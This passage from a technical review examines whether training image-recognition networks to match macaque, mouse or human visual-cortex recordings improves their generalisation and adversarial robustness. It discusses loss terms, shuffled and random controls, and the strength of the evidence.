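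## Whether training networks to match cortex improves generalisation

A correlation across existing networks can't show that similarity to cortex causes better generalisation, because the networks also differ in design, training images and overall quality. Training the same network with and without a reward for matching cortical recordings can give much stronger evidence of causation. Several groups have done this, but most tested resistance to noise or adversarial attacks, and only one of the experiments below used sketches and silhouettes.

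### Adding recordings to the training objective

A network learns through many small changes to its weights, each of which reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make the network more like IT as well, researchers add a second term to the loss. With CKA, the inner-product measure, the simplest version is

total loss = L_labels + λ(1 − CKA(network layer, macaque IT))

L_labels is the average of −ln p over a set of labelled photographs, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This term keeps the network good at classification. The second term uses the images that the monkeys saw, and it shrinks as the network's responses to them become more like IT's. λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is 1, raising CKA from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the total loss as long as L_labels increases by less than 0.1. For a single photograph, an increase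 of 0.1 corresponds to p falling from 90% to about 81%.

CKA suits training because it changes smoothly as the network's responses change. RSA with Spearman's correlation changes only when two distances swap ranks, so it rarely shows which way to adjust a weight. Linear predictivity also changes smoothly, but Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* that it is a looser constraint. The fitted weights can compensate for many changes in the network, so the predictions can stay the same while the geometry of the responses changes.

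Even a strict constraint applies only to the images used in the recordings. If shape and texture always agree in those images, the invented shape and texture encoders get the same CKA score, so the extra term favours neither. Unless the images separate the features that cortex uses from the shortcuts, the recordings can't push a network towards those features.

### IT recordings and new styles

I Gusti Bagus and colleagues tested a network trained to match macaque IT on the same twelve styles they had used to compare 155 networks. They started with CORnet-S, a shallow network with recurrent connections and a layer assigned to IT. It had already been trained to classify photographs. They continued training it with both an ImageNet loss and a CKA loss that compared its IT layer with macaque IT. They continued training a second network with the ImageNet loss alone.

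In the network trained with the CKA loss, the match to IT and the average accuracy on the new styles both increased, with a correlation of 0.67 between them. Neither improved in the network trained on ImageNet alone.

But the improvement was small. The team shows it only in a graph, where accuracy ranges from about 52% to at most 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The gain is therefore at most about eight percentage points, and it may be less than four. In the group's 2022 experiment, a readout from 71 sites in macaque IT reached 68% on new styles, though the two experiments' readouts were not matched in size.

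The correlation of 0.67 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to come from successive stages in the training of one network. A network after 600 passes through the training data is nearly the same as it was after 590, so the two points are far from independent. Any two quantities that drift during training will tend to correlate, even if neither affects the other. Correlations between unrelated random walks have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so a correlation of 0.67 between them would not be unusual. The same value across 20 separately trained networks would be much more convincing, because each network would be a new test of the relationship.

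The comparison with ImageNet training is more useful than the correlation, because it makes it unlikely that extra training time alone caused the gain. But the two networks differed in more than their similarity to IT. The one with the CKA loss also trained on the images the monkeys saw, and I Gusti Bagus and colleagues don't specify which images these were. If they were HvM images, the network had trained on the images used to fit the readout and on the source of four of the twelve test styles.

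### Ruling out generic regularisation

A network may also improve simply because the extra term acts as a regulariser, which is anything in training that restricts what a network can learn. Many regularisers make networks less sensitive to noise without using any information about the brain. Researchers can test this explanation by replacing the recordings with another target.

| Replacement | What stays the same | What it removes |
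|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | The extra term and the extra images | All visual information |
| Recordings assigned to the wrong images | The statistics of the recordings | The link between image and response |
| Responses from another network | Useful visual information | Anything specific to cortex |
| A penalty that makes the network equally smooth | Low sensitivity to small pixel changes | The recordings |

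A smooth network, whose output changes little when the pixels change slightly, will resist both noise and attacks. If the change in output is never more than C times the size of the change in the image, halving C doubles the image change needed to produce the same effect. A network could reach a low C by learning cortical features or by ignoring fine detail, and only the matched penalty would distinguish the two.

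None of these controls appears in the CORnet-S experiment. Other groups have used several of them, mostly with different tests of robustness.

### What mouse cortex adds to a shuffled target

Li and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice, where current methods can record about 8,000 neurons at once. In each session, a mouse saw 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, most of them only once. Single responses are very noisy, so the team trained a small network to predict the responses and used its predictions instead of the raw recordings. They averaged the similarities between predicted responses over eight sessions to get a similarity table for 5,000 images.

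They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images while matching this table. For each pair of recorded images, the extra term was

[artanh(S_network) − artanh(S_mouse)]²

S is the cosine of the angle between the two response patterns, after subtracting the average pattern. The function artanh stretches values near 1 and −1. Training selected which of five layers to match, usually a fairly early one.

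On images with the strongest random noise, the network was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Weighting the mouse similarities more heavily made the network more resistant to noise but slightly less accurate on clean images. Noisy images are a form of OOD data, so this is a gain in OOD accuracy, though only for one kind of degradation.

Two control targets, shuffled mouse similarities and similarities from a layer of VGG-19, also helped with noise, but less. The team used the same targets when testing adversarial robustness. The table shows the median size of the smallest change that made each network fail, measured as the largest change to any pixel or as the overall (Euclidean) size.

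| Target | Largest pixel change | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

By either measure, the shuffled target produced about half of the total gain, and that half can't depend on how the mouse responded to particular images. The other half is evidence that the content of the target matters, but the absolute effect is modest. Li and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that withstood pixel changes more than eight times as large (0.029).

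It is also uncertain how much of the information in the similarities came from the mouse. Similarities computed directly from the recordings did not give the same boost as those computed from a network's predictions, which the team attributes to noise in the recordings. That is plausible, but the network was heavily regularised and may have added its own smoothness. A useful control would replace the mouse similarities with those of a similar small network trained on something else.

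*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) tests whether the recordings are necessary. It follows the same approach but takes the target similarities from the images' pixels. This also makes networks more robust, mainly against high-frequency perturbations, which change fine detail. The mouse cortex recordings may therefore help partly by giving networks a general preference for coarser structure, which researchers can produce without recording from any animal.

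Li and colleagues also mention preliminary improvements in transfer to new domains and in learning from few examples, but they give no figures. These improvements would be more relevant to sketches than the noise and attack results are.

### Macaque recordings and corrupted images

Comparisons using macaque V1 give less evidence that the benefit comes from cortical content. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which random data with similar statistics helped about as much as the recordings. These include the work in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), which reported that matching a network to neural data improved its adversarial robustness.

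Jain and colleagues matched three layers of a small network, CORnet-Z, to recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT. They tested it on CIFAR-100 photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, none of which appeared in training. They trained each version from the same ten random starting points as the ordinary network, so they could compare them run by run.

They tried three ways of rewarding a match. Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) passes the network's responses and the cortical recordings through two small networks, one for each, and maximises the correlation between the outputs. InfoNCE makes the network's response to an image closer to the cortical response to that image than to cortical responses to other images. VICReg brings the two responses together while keeping each varied across images and reducing duplication among its dimensions.

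| Method, with all three areas | Corruptions with better accuracy | Effect of randomising the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA | 0 of 19 | Large |
| InfoNCE | 2 of 19 | None |
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | Mild |

InfoNCE's gains are hard to attribute to cortex because randomising the recordings made no difference. DCCA's results depended on the recordings, but it didn't improve robustness when the team matched networks to all three areas. Only VICReg both improved accuracy on some corruptions and depended on the recordings, though only mildly.

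Matching IT alone with DCCA helped with two corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression, but gave no significant gain on the other 17. The networks classified only about 45% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images correctly, so a better network might benefit more or have less left to gain.

### Human-like errors and the limit of new categories

The group behind CORnet-S had earlier used IT recordings to make networks more robust and more human-like. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from IT in six macaques and fine-tuned networks to match the recordings while preserving the networks' accuracy at recognising objects. By varying the training conditions, they produced networks that differed in how similar they were to IT.

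The networks' similarity to IT cortex was tested on animals whose recordings had not been used for training, and on two sets of images with different statistics, so the networks cannot merely have learned the peculiarities of a few recording sites. Networks more similar to IT also agreed more closely with people about which images are hard, and they were more robust to adversarial attacks. Because this trend holds across networks trained under different conditions, it is better evidence than a trend across the epochs of one training run.

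These improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. For example, a network trained to match IT responses to cars and faces might become more robust for those categories but not for umbrellas. This fits the ridge formula, in which agreement on familiar images does not determine the response to a sufficiently different image.

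The result is a serious limitation for generalisation in the usual sense. Someone who wants a network to handle sketches of a thousand categories may need recordings that cover those categories. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets to increase the gains. Their findings concern human-like errors and adversarial robustness, so they support the small gain on new styles only indirectly.

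### Guiding networks with human fMRI

Networks trained to match human recordings differ more clearly from the random and shuffled controls. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that their group had trained to classify photographs while matching fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each of seven networks was trained to match its second-to-last layer to a different area, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), a higher-order part of the ventral stream.

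Adversarial robustness increased as the area guiding training moved from V1 to TO. Controls that used random signals, or V1 or TO responses assigned to the wrong images, did not reproduce the gains. The pattern was stable across five runs of each network. This is strong evidence that the link between images and responses matters, at least for attacks on a 50-category version of ImageNet.

Shao and colleagues asked whether the networks were more robust because they relied on different spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that give its overall layout to fine ones that give its texture. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of cycles across the image. Earlier work had found that people recognise objects mainly through a narrow middle band, which here is 28 to 56 cycles per image.

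The team measured each network's reliance on different frequencies by looking at which ones adversarial attacks used to fool it. Across the seven guided networks and three controls, robustness correlated strongly with reliance on the human band (0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87), and negatively with reliance on the finest detail (−0.81). On these figures alone, the human band seems to explain almost all of the gain in robustness.

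The team then scrambled the position of the wave patterns outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, so that only that band kept useful structure. This shifted the networks' reliance as intended. Networks pushed towards the human band or towards both bands became less robust. Those pushed towards low frequencies became slightly more robust at best, even though their reliance had shifted much further than that of the guided networks.

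A correlation of 0.98 therefore did not predict the effect of an intervention, which is a reason to be cautious about the much lower correlations between cortical similarity and OOD accuracy. Scrambling the training images may not create the same kind of preference as in cortex, where individual neurons are tuned to different frequencies. But the result makes it unlikely that a general preference for coarse structure explains the whole effect.

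The low-frequency networks also serve as an approximate control for smoothness, although the team did not match them to the guided networks for sensitivity to small pixel changes. Measured by RSA, most of the low-frequency networks were no closer to V1, V4 or TO than ordinary networks.

The brain responses may still have contributed fairly coarse information. Shao and colleagues report that giving networks only broad geometric properties of the human responses can qualitatively reproduce the pattern of robustness. Higher areas also group images by category more strongly, so part of what a network gains from matching TO may be extra information about the labels. Testing this explanation would take a target built from broad categories, like the eight classes that Mehta and Bonner used, because shuffling the recordings destroys the label information along with everything else.

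### Building V1 into the network

Researchers can also build in cortical features directly. The 2020 paper *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* introduced VOneNet, which replaces the start of a network with a fixed model of V1. The model has oriented filters, two kinds of response based on V1 cells, and random variation like that of real neurons. It explained V1 responses to textures and noise better than any standard ImageNet network in the comparison.

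Adding this stage to ResNet-50, AlexNet or CORnet-S made each network substantially more robust on a combined test of adversarial attacks and common corruptions. But the random variation played a large part in the resistance to white-box attacks, in which the attacker can inspect the network. These attacks use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases the error most. Random variation can hide the gradient, so an attack may fail even though a small damaging change exists.

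The seven networks that Hoak and colleagues left out of their comparison were VOneNet variants, which failed to run under AutoAttack. This failure raises the same concern. It leaves the variants' robustness to attack uncertain, but doesn't show that they are fragile.

The objection does not apply to common corruptions, because blurring an image or adding noise to it does not require a gradient. The corruption results are therefore more useful evidence about OOD accuracy. They suggest that V1-like processing helps with degraded photographs, but a front end that filters edges and textures may not help a network recognise an object from its outline.

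### How robust is IT itself?

All of these experiments on attacks are based on the assumption that cortex is robust enough for networks to benefit from copying it. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations* by designing adversarial images to change the activity of neurons in the macaque visual system. They conclude that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as the corresponding biological responses, and that the common belief that copying cortex helps might not be well founded.

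If this is right, matching IT could make an ordinary network more robust, but only up to a level that adversarial training can already reach. People are hardly affected by such small changes to an image, so their stability may come partly from how the brain combines the responses of many neurons. The evidence that readouts from IT transfer well to new styles still holds, because it concerns a different kind of robustness.

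Adversarial training doesn't reliably make networks more like cortex either. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks predict V1 responses better than ordinary ones in both architectures it tests. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* finds no improvement for V4 and IT in nine such networks. It compares how strongly the network's and the cortex's responses to each image favour one category over another. Ren and Bashivan found a better match to V4 using linear predictivity, so the result depends on the measure as well as the cortical area.

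### Using human judgements instead

Networks could also be trained to match human similarity judgements. Collecting these requires no surgery or scanner, so researchers can cover far more objects than they can with IT recordings. That could ease the problem with new categories that Dapello and colleagues found. But the judgements also reflect everything a person knows about the objects, so if training on them improved generalisation, that would not show that features specific to visual cortex were responsible.

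In the 2025 *Nature* paper on abstraction levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted networks to fit human similarity judgements, then tested how well they learned a category from one example and handled shifts in the kind of image. The networks and test images differed from those in the CORnet-S experiment, so the results can't show whether human judgements or IT recordings are the better target. A fair comparison would fine-tune copies of one network on the same images, some with IT recordings and others with human judgements, then test them all on the same sketches. It would also need shuffled versions of both targets as controls, since either target can act as a generic regulariser.
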